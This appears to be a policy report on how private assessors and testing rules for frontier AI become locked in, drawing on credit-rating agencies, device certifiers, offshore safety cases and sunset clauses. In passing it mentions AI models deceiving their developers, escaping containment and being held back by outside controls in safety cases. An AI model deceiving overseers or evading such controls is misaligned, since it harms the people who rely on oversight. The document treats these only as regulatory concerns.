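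Credit-rating agencies are private firms that grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) changed its rules on how much capital brokers must hold, requiring less against highly rated bonds. The rules counted only ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", a phrase the SEC did not define, and its staff accepted Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch.

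Other regulators then used the same category to decide what banks, insurers and money-market funds could safely own, and Congress wrote it into several statutes. The SEC recognised only four more agencies before 2000, and mergers reduced the total to three again. A newcomer needed a national reputation to qualify, but building one was hard when investors needed ratings from firms that already had one. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that the agencies were in effect selling "regulatory licenses". Borrowers would pay for a rating because the rules made it valuable, even if investors learned little from it.

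By then the agencies earned most of their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crash for the US government, Moody's gave its top grade, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83 per cent of those it had rated triple-A in 2006.

A Senate subcommittee reported in 2011 that the credit rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's had tightened their mortgage models in 2006 but had not used them to retest securities they had already rated. Retesting would have cost money and led to downgrades that upset their clients. An AI assessor that devised a better test of hacking ability would have similar reasons not to run it on AI models it had already passed. The SEC could not order the agencies to change their rating models, because a 2006 law barred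 it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required federal agencies to review their rules within a year and replace references to credit ratings with other standards of creditworthiness, but the replacements took much longer.

| What the rule covered | When regulators removed the ratings |
|---|---|
| Simplified registration of new bonds | July 2011 |
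| Bonds that national banks may own | June 2012 |
| Brokers' capital, the 1975 rule | December 2013 |
| Money-market funds | September 2015 |
| Trading by banks that are selling a new bond issue | June 2023 |

Another part of Dodd-Frank exposed the agencies to lawsuits over ratings that companies included in their offering documents. The agencies immediately refused to let companies include them. SEC rules required those ratings for public offerings of some bonds backed by loans, so companies could no longer offer those bonds publicly. Within days, SEC staff allowed the offerings to resume by promising not to enforce the requirement, and that November they extended the promise indefinitely.

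This meets two of the three tests for lock-in quite well. The SEC had proposed removing many of the references in 2008 but put off most of the changes after investors objected, so the arrangement had survived a serious attempt at reform. The agencies' place in the market also made change difficult. But it is unclear whether a better alternative was available. Banks now have to judge bonds for themselves, and a bank that wants to hold less capital has a reason to judge them generously.

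State insurance regulators moved much faster. In 2009 and 2010 they stopped relying on ratings for mortgage securities and hired the investment firms PIMCO and BlackRock to estimate losses instead. Bo Becker and Marcus Opp found in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking* (2013) that by 2012 the new method required about a fifth of the capital that ratings would have required, so insurers had a strong reason to support it. Regulators can replace an assessor quickly when the assessed companies benefit, but the change may not benefit the public.

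### Europe's shortage of device certifiers

In the European Union, makers of most higher-risk medical devices need a certificate from a *notified body*, usually a private firm that a national authority has approved. The maker chooses the notified body and pays it. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The notified body responsible for checking the company's quality system had missed this.

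The EU adopted a stricter Medical Device Regulation in 2017. Makers had to provide more clinical evidence, and notified bodies had to show more expertise and apply for approval again. Roughly eighty bodies had been certifying devices at the start of the decade. Only about twenty had approval under the new regulation when it took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic.

Device makers had until May 2024 to replace most of their old certificates. By October 2022, they had submitted 8,120 applications, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. More than 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. Hospitals might have lost devices they relied on, many of them safe.

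In March 2023, the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. To qualify, a maker had to apply by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by September of that year. The EU also postponed its separate rules for diagnostic tests in 2022 and again in 2024.

A maker could keep selling a device under its old certificate only if it made no significant change to the design or purpose. A substantially improved version had to wait for a new certificate. The shortage of certifiers therefore protected old devices from the new standard and delayed improved ones.

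The extension was probably the right decision, because the alternative was to withdraw thousands of devices at once. But it makes the next deadline less believable, and makers that paid for an early assessment may regret it. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a wider revision that would end the five-year limit on certificates. This would spare the notified bodies some work, but it would also remove an occasion to reassess old devices.

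### Licensing AI assessors

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, relies on private assessors but gives officials more control over their methods than the SEC has over ratings. An applicant for an IVO licence must submit a plan that sets out its benchmarks and other methods and explains how they will keep pace with changes in frontier AI development. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security may grant the licence only after finding that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

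The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if technology makes its methods obsolete. An IVO also loses its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless it identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix that the developer did not make. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, which could reveal that the IVO's tests have become too easy.

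Revocation may be too drastic to use. Suppose three IVOs serve five developers, and all three use much the same test for biological risks. If the Under Secretary found that test obsolete, the bill would require all three licences to be revoked, leaving nobody to assess the developers. An Under Secretary who foresaw this might avoid making the finding, much as the SEC's staff backed down when the rating agencies withdrew their cooperation. The regulations could reduce the problem by giving IVOs a fixed period to replace an ageing test before anyone declares it obsolete.

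It is also unclear how easily an IVO could improve its methods. The bill has no procedure for amending an approved plan. An IVO loses its licence for departing from the plan only if this materially impairs its work, so adopting a better test should not put the licence at risk. A cautious IVO would still want written permission first, and the wait would discourage small improvements.

The bill protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The one exception is death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which does not include acting consistently with the IVO's obligations and the applicable rules. Without this protection, few firms might accept the work, since a single mistake could bankrupt them. But it also weakens an IVO's incentive to look beyond the methods in its plan.

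The bill handles capacity better than the European device rules did. The largest developers it covers need not hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement". This avoids a fixed deadline that arrives before there are any assessors. However, one IVO with room for one client would start the one-year period for all of these developers. If no other IVOs qualified within the year, the developers it could not take on would be breaking the law through no fault of their own, and Congress would face pressure to postpone the duty. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence, which should give legislators some warning.

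An overloaded IVO would not delay a launch, because the bill does not require an assessment before each release. Sexton sees this as a serious gap, since neither an IVO nor an official has to decide in advance whether a model should be blocked. Sexton also warns that IVOs could become rubber stamps, because developers would pay them.

### Assessors that answer to the developer

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would also require outside evaluators, but they would only have to register with the Commerce Department. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

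An evaluator under this bill could adopt a better test as soon as it became available, without needing anyone's approval. Open registration would also make it harder for a few early firms to keep out competitors the way the rating agencies did. These are advantages if the evaluators want to improve.

Evaluators might not adopt better tests, because one whose new test found more faults could lose clients to one that kept the old test. A rule against paying for a favourable result does not stop a developer from hiring a different evaluator next year. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), which quotes him, also criticises the draft bill for never letting the Commerce Department set standards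 for evaluators. The bill would also override state laws on third-party evaluation, so only Congress could correct the problem.

Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough", and has suggested that future proposals will address some of the other criticisms.

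An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers good evidence on the effect of choosing one's own assessor. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes a trial involving 473 factories, on which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator. Factories in the comparison group kept choosing and paying their auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team check some of their readings.

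Auditors under the old arrangement often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Those under the new arrangement were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so its results do not separate the effect of random assignment from that of the checks. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgment about whether a developer manages its risks well. A hacking test is more like the pollution reading, because a second team can repeat it.

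A frontier AI law could copy most of this arrangement. Developers would pay into a fund, and a regulator would assign the assessor and occasionally send another to repeat the tests. Khan mentions rotation and independent selection as standard remedies for auditors' dependence on the companies they audit. But with only a few qualified assessors, random assignment would make little difference, and nearly all of them might already have worked for every developer.

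### The first auditors under the White House accord

The accord of September 2026 lets developers choose their own auditors. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The timetable that the six signatories accepted in December calls for auditors by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. According to Stan, each company is also to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a roadmap for the controls by the end of December, and aims to convene an independent board committee by the end of January to review compliance.

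An audit firm that starts work before the standards are settled could point out gaps in a draft, but it might then have to judge controls it had helped design. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this conflict and correctly notes that the accord does not define who may audit or what independence requires. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who qualifies.

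Because there is no agreed method, the companies and their auditors will probably start from formats they already know. Many technology companies buy SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines their controls over customers' data. Desai describes a new service that combines a SOC 2 examination with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. An accountant can readily check whether staff followed a written procedure, but discovering that the procedure fails to cover a dangerous capability takes different skills.

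These early choices could easily carry over into law. The FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits of whether developers comply with their own safety frameworks. The requirement would cover a wider group of developers, those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. These audits are separate from the IVO assessment, and the auditor would not need a licence. The audits would have to follow "generally accepted auditing approaches", and the auditor would need experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. If the bill passed in 2027, the accord's auditors would be among the few firms with that experience, and their reports would be among the few examples of an accepted approach.

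Several things could prevent this. Six companies might hire six auditors whose methods differ too much for a common practice to emerge. Illinois already requires third-party assessment, and its law could produce a rival format with legal force. A federal regulator could also write detailed audit rules before the first reports have much influence. The signatories do not present the accord as final, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start".

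The contracts and reports will be better evidence than these statements. If the companies publish what their auditors examined, outsiders can check whether the scope widens after an incident that the first audits missed. A wider scope would be evidence against lock-in. So would a company replacing an accounting firm with a more technical assessor, or an auditor adopting a harder test and keeping the client. If the scope stayed the same after someone demonstrated a better method, the next question would be who rejected that method and whether they paid for the audit.

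## Which legal design features make revision easier?

An assessor with a better test may have to wait for someone to change the rule that prescribes the old one. How long that takes depends largely on whether the rule is in a statute, a regulation or a technical standard, because legislatures, agencies and standards committees follow very different procedures.

### One test at five levels

Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could help someone without laboratory training make a biological weapon. Its test has 300 questions, and a developer must add safeguards if the model answers more than 40 per cent of them correctly. Eighteen months later, every new model scores above 90 per cent. The government's biologists want to replace the questions with a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks, some with the model's help and some without.

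If the assessment questions are in a statute, only the legislature can replace them, through the same process it used to pass the law. Legislators can amend a statute within months if they agree, as the EU's did when they agreed to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties, but they may never do so if they disagree.

Legislators can also let officials choose the test by regulation. An American agency would then use notice and comment, and the sixteen rules GAO studied took just over four years on average. The nearest European equivalent is a *delegated act*, which the Commission can use to fill in or amend the less essential parts of a law. Under the AI Act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object to one, and either can extend the period by another three months.

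A committee could put the test in a technical standard and revise it whenever its members reach consensus, although JTC 21's experience suggests that this could take years. The revision may have no legal effect at first. A US federal regulation that cites an outside standard adopts only one edition, so the agency has to amend the regulation before a newer edition applies. In 2022 the federal workplace safety agency still required forklifts to meet a design standard from 1969, and had only just proposed an update.

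A code of practice is usually quicker. Independent experts finished the EU's code for general-purpose AI models a little over nine months after their first meeting, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

In guidance, an agency explains how it intends to apply the law. If the 300 questions were in guidance, officials could replace them within weeks. However, a developer could propose a different test, and an American court might strike down guidance that the agency treats as binding.

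| Level | Who can replace the test | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Months if everyone agrees, otherwise years or never |
| Regulation | A US agency, or the European Commission unless Parliament or the Council objects | One to fourteen years in GAO's US sample; three to six months for EU objections, after drafting |
| Technical standard | A standards committee, and often the authority that cites the standard | Usually years |
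| Code of practice | The regulator and outside experts, with developers deciding whether to sign | About nine months for the first EU code |
| Guidance | The agency alone | Weeks, once a replacement exists |

Drafters often split a requirement between legal levels, and the level that is slowest to change can then delay revision of the rest. For example, a statute might set a 40 per cent pass mark for a test whose questions are in guidance. Officials could quickly replace the questions with a trial that compares novices working with and without the model. But if novices completed three tasks out of ten on their own and five with the model's help, a 40 per cent mark would be no use for judging that result, and the legislature would still have to act. It would be better for the statute to name the harm and leave both the test and its pass mark to officials.

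Definitions in a statute cause the same difficulty. The June draft of the Great American AI Act did not require a catastrophe to arise from a single incident, and it did not count a model's deception of its developer as a safety incident, as the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out. The FRONTIER Act, which the U.S. House of Representatives received in July, does both. Its drafters could make these changes in a few weeks because nothing had passed. If the bill becomes law, reversing either change will take an act of Congress.

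Revision is quickest when the test is left to the developer, which can rewrite its own safety framework in an afternoon, but can also weaken it just as quickly. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked that "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. The letter does not specify at which level the government should set them. The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. Officials would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and developers could change the rest, but they would have to publish a justification for any significant change within 30 days.

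### Reviews on a timetable

Many laws require officials to review a rule every few years. GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) covered nine federal agencies that had completed more than 1,300 reviews since 2001. Reviews required by law most often ended with no change to the rule, while reviews that agencies chose to do led to changes more often. Agencies presumably choose rules they already suspect are out of date, so this difference doesn't prove that compulsory reviews are useless, but it suggests that a review date on its own achieves little.

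Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for a more demanding practice they called *planned adaptation*, in which officials revise a programme's rules in the light of new knowledge and also take steps to produce that knowledge. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), they examined 32 American programmes in health, safety and environmental regulation and found that only five qualified. They call this an initial survey, so the proportion is only a rough guide to how rare such programmes are.

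The US limits on fine particles in the air are among the best examples of rules designed to be revised. Since 1977, the Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its main air quality limits every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. In 1997 the EPA set its first limits for particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres, including a yearly average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Industry groups disputed the two main studies linking these particles to early deaths, partly because outsiders could not examine the confidential health records behind them.

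Congress responded by paying for more research and asking the National Research Council to advise on priorities. The Health Effects Institute, which receives money from both the EPA and vehicle makers, reanalysed the original records and confirmed the main findings in 2000. The EPA tightened the daily limit in 2006, then lowered the yearly limit to 12 micrograms in 2012 and to 9 in 2024.

Even this programme ran late, with the three decisions after 1997 taking nine, six and eight years. Health groups sued over missed deadlines, and their case was easier to make because the law set a definite date. In 2006 the EPA also rejected its scientific committee's advice to lower the yearly limit, and in 2009 a court told it to reconsider. The timetable worked because people outside the agency had the evidence and the legal right to insist on it.

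The FRONTIER Act has parts of this arrangement. The Under Secretary would have to review the regulations on developers' frameworks at least once a year and update them as "necessary or appropriate". Incident reports and IVO assessments would supply some evidence. The bill requires the Under Secretary to publish the outcome of the two-yearly review of thresholds, but not of the yearly review. It also sets no review date for the regulations on IVOs. These contain the minimum requirements for assessments, which will probably go out of date faster than the other rules.

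The Great American AI Act draft has a better model in its chapter on jobs. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the Labor Department would publish employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI. It would have to check their accuracy periodically and keep a public archive of every forecast and its score. An AI regulator could treat safety tests similarly. Assessors would record what they expected a model to do after release. Officials would later compare these predictions with reported incidents, and a test whose predictions kept failing would be hard to defend.

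### Rules that expire

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. Anyone who can veto changes to an ordinary statute can protect the existing rule. Under a sunset clause, they can end the rule by vetoing its renewal, so the rule's supporters have to bargain with people they could otherwise ignore.

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 35 other American states followed within about five years, mostly to make legislatures re-examine agencies and licensing boards. Richard Kearney found in *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (1990) that a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews took a lot of legislators' time and seldom ended an agency of any importance.

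Texas kept its sunset system and gave it a permanent staff. Most state agencies expire every twelve years unless the legislature renews them, and the staff of a sunset commission study each agency first. By the commission's own count, legislators have adopted about 80 per cent of its recommendations since 2001. Most agencies survive, but often with changes. The expiry date draws the legislature's attention to an agency, and the staff have proposals ready by then.

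The Patriot Act shows how renewal can become a formality. Congress passed it six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In early 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. It then extended the other two several times, along with a similar power enacted in 2004, without changing them much. Meanwhile, the government was secretly using one of these powers to collect records of most Americans' phone calls.

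Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. The powers lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress passed a law ending the bulk collection. The expiry date mattered a great deal in 2015 because defenders of the programme could not wait for its critics to give up. Earlier expiry dates had passed without much effect because the critics lacked the facts. If Congress gave a classified AI benchmark an expiry date, most legislators would also lack the facts when deciding whether to renew it.

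Sunset clauses can also end rules that nearly everyone wants to keep. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection when they share information about attacks. It lapsed on 30 September 2025 for six weeks, largely because a dispute over the federal budget delayed its extension. The draft Great American AI Act would extend it to 2035, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

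The same draft contained a three-year sunset that applied only to the section overriding state laws on AI development. The summary gives no end date for developers' duties or the licensing of IVOs. After three years Congress would have had to decide whether to keep the override, but nothing would have forced it to review an outdated federal test. The draft authorised CAISI's $100 million a year only for 2027 to 2029. An expiring budget can also prompt legislators to revisit a subject, though it may leave the agency without money for new tests.

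### From Piper Alpha to the safety case

Legislators can reduce the need for revision by setting a goal and requiring each company to show how it meets that goal. The company usually does this in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after a disaster.

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On the evening of 6 July 1988, its crew started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed a safety valve from the pipework for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. The fire then burst pipelines carrying gas from other platforms, and 167 people died.

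Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, published his report in 1990. The night shift should have learned about the missing valve through the platform's permit system, but staff had not followed it properly for some time. A government inspector had visited only weeks before the fire and had not noticed. Cullen thought the existing regulations were too detailed and encouraged companies to comply with each item without considering how an accident might unfold. He recommended that every operator examine its own hazards and submit a safety case.

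The government accepted all of his recommendations. Regulations from 1992 eventually barred operators from running an installation unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, had accepted its safety case. An operator might claim, for example, that the crew could shelter from a gas fire until help arrived, and support this with calculations of how long the shelter's walls would last. If engineers later found a better way to calculate the heat, the operator could use it without waiting for anyone to amend a regulation.

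Operators still need the HSE to accept major changes to a case. At first, they also had to resubmit the whole document every three years. New regulations in 2005 replaced this with a thorough review at least every five years, partly because the resubmissions took so much effort. British waters have not had another platform fire on the scale of Piper Alpha, but this is weak evidence for safety cases in particular, because such fires are rare anywhere and companies also improved their equipment after 1988.

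### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, entered service in 1969. On 2 September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, shortly after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who reviewed the accident for the government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct.

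The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. It should have identified the danger of putting fuel pipes next to the duct. Haddon-Cave found that almost everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over thirty years, and had treated the work as documenting this. BAE left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and did not make this clear to the ministry when it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not check the reports properly before supporting them.

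New evidence did not lead anyone to reopen the safety case either. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave counts among several missed warnings. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who operate the equipment write them. He also suggested calling them "risk cases" so that the writers would look for danger.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), MIT engineer Nancy Leveson makes the more general objection that people asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She recommends trying to show that it is unsafe instead. An assessor of AI models can do this by trying to defeat the safeguards, but a developer writing the safety case a week before launch has little reason to try as hard.

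### Safety cases for AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. If the model is too capable for that, the developer can argue that outside controls would stop it, or that the model is trustworthy enough not to cause harm. The fourth kind relies on the judgment of AI advisers whose credibility the developer has already established.

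A developer might first argue that its model cannot help a novice, citing a score of 25 per cent on the 300-question biology test. When the next model scores 92 per cent, that argument fails. Without any change to the law, the developer could then run the laboratory trial to see whether the model really helps, or argue that its filters would block dangerous requests and produce evidence about the filters.

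That is a large advantage in a field that moves this fast. But someone has to notice when an argument no longer holds, and AI developers have far less accident data to check it against than offshore operators do. An official could easily accept a long, well-organised document because no single page was wrong.

Developers could make this less likely by stating in each safety case what evidence would overturn it. For example, a developer relying on filters might write that the case lapses if anyone gets a complete answer to a prohibited question within ten hours of trying. An assessor who got one in six hours would not have to reargue the whole document. The Nimrod safety case had no such condition for a burst duct.

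It also matters whether anyone can reject a safety case. The HSE can stop an offshore installation from operating. The FRONTIER Act's test is whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Safety cases suit that kind of goal, but no official or IVO has to accept the argument before release. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so a safety case under it would work more like an offshore one. The EU's code is in between. A signatory must explain in its report on each model why the risks are acceptable, but it does not have to wait for the AI Office to agree.

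### What the current texts provide

The table compares what each text makes people review with what they would then have to do to change it.

| Text | Occasion for review | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Framework regulations every year; thresholds every two years | Notice and comment for every regulation; an act of Congress for most definitions |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | The override of state laws expires after three years | An act of Congress to renew the override |
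| SAFE AI Act | No interval in the sponsors' announcement | Depends on what the bill leaves to the new regulator |
| MONITOR Act | Each new model needs approval | Depends on whether the approval criteria are in the statute |
| California S.B. 53 | Officials advise on key definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027 | An act of the state legislature |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office encourages reviews "as appropriate" | A new text, which developers can decline to sign |

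The FRONTIER Act has the most explicit timetable but one of the slower procedures. Every regulation must follow section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how US agencies make rules, which requires public notice and comment with a few exceptions. Hashim and colleagues describe the November revision as the least prescriptive of the three main bills, which could make it easier to update if officials can fill in the details through a simpler procedure.

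The bill's deadlines could also give developers' early choices more influence than its sponsors intended. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue regulations on frameworks, IVOs and modifications to models, but none of the sixteen rules in GAO's sample took less than about a year. The office would also be new, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that only one line in the definitions establishes it. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year of enactment whether or not the regulations were ready. If the regulations took two years, companies would already have built departments around their own frameworks, and officials might find it easier to approve those frameworks.

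The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have said more about what it would require than about how it would be updated. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced that the bill would include federal safety requirements, incident reports and civil penalties. Don Beyer, another sponsor, said in November that they were still seeking advice on the text. It is easiest to decide at this stage that a test should go in a regulation or guidance, since moving it out of a statute later would take another statute.

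The MONITOR Act would require a regulator to approve each release, which would give the regulator a chance to reconsider the tests each time. An official who doubted the biology questions could ask the next developer for the laboratory trial as well, if the law allowed it. But if the statute listed the tests a model must pass, she might have to approve a model that passed them all, despite her doubts.

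California's Department of Technology will review definitions such as "frontier model" every year and recommend whether to change them, but legislators can ignore its advice. Still, publishing the advice makes it harder for them to say that they did not know a definition was out of date. Other governments may read it too. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the way California implements its law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

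### Looking at a rule and changing it

A simple calculation shows why a review clause can do so little. Suppose officials review a test every R years and need D years to replace it once they find a fault. If faults appear at random times, officials find each one after R/2 years on average. An outdated test therefore stays in use for an average of

R/2 + D years.

| Time between reviews | Time to replace the test | Average time an outdated test stays in use |
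|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 years | 4 years 6 months |
| 1 month | 4 years | 4 years 2 weeks |
| 1 year | 1 year | 1 year 6 months |
| 1 year | 2 months | 8 months |

If the procedure for changing a test takes four years, reviewing the test monthly instead of yearly saves less than six months. Putting the test in guidance that officials can replace in two months saves almost four years, even with yearly reviews. This calculation assumes that officials act on every fault they find, but GAO's study of mandatory reviews gives little reason to expect that.

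The FRONTIER Act's yearly review, California's advice on definitions and expert reports to legislators all affect R. The right under section 553 to petition an agency to change a rule also affects it, because a biologist can raise the problem without waiting for the next review. A sunset clause also forces a review, and the law expires if the legislature does nothing, but the legislature still has to go through every step of passing a law to renew or revise it.

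Governments can lower D by keeping the test and its pass mark out of the statute, and by setting goals that a developer can meet with new evidence. They can also start work on a replacement early. If CAISI ran the laboratory trial alongside the 300 questions for a year, it would have results to compare when it dropped the questions. This preparation costs money every year, including years when the old test turns out to be fine.

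Supporters of private verification think competition could reduce D further. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place" will fail. He prefers competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. A verifier could replace its biology test without rulemaking. But the July bill protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, so most of their accountability would have to come from the risk of losing a licence.

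An Under Secretary could get much of the same speed under the bill as written, because Section 553 exempts guidance and general statements of policy from notice and comment. The Under Secretary could go through notice and comment once, for a regulation that requires developers to test for biological risks with a method that still distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones. Guidance would then list the methods that officials currently consider good enough, and officials could revise the list each spring. A developer might persuade a court that the list was really a binding rule, but this would be less likely if officials had approved at least one method that was not on it.

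## Should an assessment regime be easy to change?

Officials who can revise a list of approved test methods every year can also weaken it. A new administration might oppose testing, or a developer might find a senior official willing to relax the requirements. Some people therefore want assessment rules that are hard to change, even if a few outdated tests survive as a result. Others think nobody yet knows enough about frontier AI to lock in rules for long.

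### The case for rules that last

Companies invest more readily when they can predict the rules. Suppose a secure biology laboratory would cost an assessor 30 million dollars and earn 10 million in each year that the law requires its test. If the requirement will last ten years, the laboratory is clearly worth building. But if there is an even chance at the end of each year that the government will drop the test, the laboratory will earn only 20 million on average, and the assessor will not build it.

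American wind power went through something similar. Developers installed about 13 gigawatts of turbines in 2012, when a federal tax credit was due to expire, and only about 1 gigawatt in 2013. Congress renewed the credit in the first days of January 2013, but by then developers had few projects ready to build. (Part of the drop came from companies rushing to finish in 2012.)

This argument supports making a regime predictable, which doesn't require making it permanent. A test that changes every January with a year's notice is easier to plan for than an old law that officials suddenly use in a new way, as they did with export controls on Anthropic's Fable. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. Provisional orders would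 expire after 45 days and final orders after 90, and the Secretary of Commerce could renew a final order only on a new finding. Developers would know what officials could do to them and for how long, even if the tests behind an order kept changing.

The second argument for durable rules is that safety duties need protection from lobbying and changes of government. A handful of companies pay for an assessment that benefits millions of people who will never hear of it, and those companies can lobby repeatedly for weaker requirements.

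President Biden's 2023 order on AI shows how quickly a duty can disappear. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes a rule, proposed by the Commerce Department under that order, that would have required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety test results and the measures protecting their model weights. The companies did not object to the basic idea, and Winter and Bullock estimate that about five of them would have had to send one email every few months. But some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on directing industry. The department abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

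CAISI's voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived the same change of president, but the companies had their own reasons to continue them. The reporting duty would probably have lasted longer if it had been in a statute, since Congress would have had to repeal it, but officials who disliked it could still have declined to enforce it.

### Which reforms survive

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several American reforms after they became law. The reforms served a broad public interest at the expense of organised groups. Some lasted for decades, and others were undone within a few years.

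The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks in return for lower rates. The lobbyists and congressional committees that had created those breaks remained, and over the following years Congress added new ones and raised the top rate. A 1996 farm law held up even less well. It replaced subsidies linked to crop prices with fixed payments that were supposed to shrink. When prices fell, Congress sent farmers emergency money, and in 2002 it brought back price-linked subsidies.

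Airline deregulation lasted. The 1978 law phased out the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled fares and routes. Airlines then rebuilt their networks around large hubs, and new low-fare carriers entered the market. An airline that wanted the old system back no longer had an agency to lobby, and its competitors had spent heavily on the new one.

Patashnik argues that a reform lasts if it changes who has power and what people invest in, and that the wording of the law matters less. For frontier AI, this suggests that a duty to undergo assessment would be more likely to last once assessors were established, insurers used their reports, and developers had built their release schedules around assessment.

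Assessors' investments also lock in an assessment regime. An assessor with a $30 million laboratory will defend the duty to test for biological risks, but it will defend the particular test the laboratory was built to run just as hard. Governments can reduce this problem by licensing assessors for their competence in a field instead of for one method. If the test changed, an assessor would still lose money on old equipment but would keep its place in the market.

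### Easy to tighten, easy to weaken

The third argument is that a flexible rule is as easy to weaken as to strengthen. People who imagine a flexible regime tend to picture officials they agree with, but if an agency can replace a test in two months, its next head can replace it with an easier one just as quickly.

Legislators can sometimes make a rule easier to tighten than to weaken. Under American law, for example, the Energy Department may tighten energy efficiency standards for household appliances but may not weaken them. In January 2001, the outgoing Clinton administration issued a demanding standard for air conditioners. The Bush administration tried to replace it with a weaker one, and in 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that it could not.

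A court can compare two efficiency standards because each is a number on the same scale. It would be much harder to decide whether replacing 300 biology questions with a laboratory trial weakens an AI assessment, because the trial might catch models that the questions missed and pass some that they would have caught. A ban on weakening AI tests would invite a lawsuit over nearly every improvement, and it would also preserve requirements that turned out to be useless.

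The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold has the opposite bias, since officials could raise it but not lower it. A one-way rule can therefore favor either stricter or looser regulation, and choosing one requires guessing which kind of mistake future officials are more likely to make.

### The case for keeping options open

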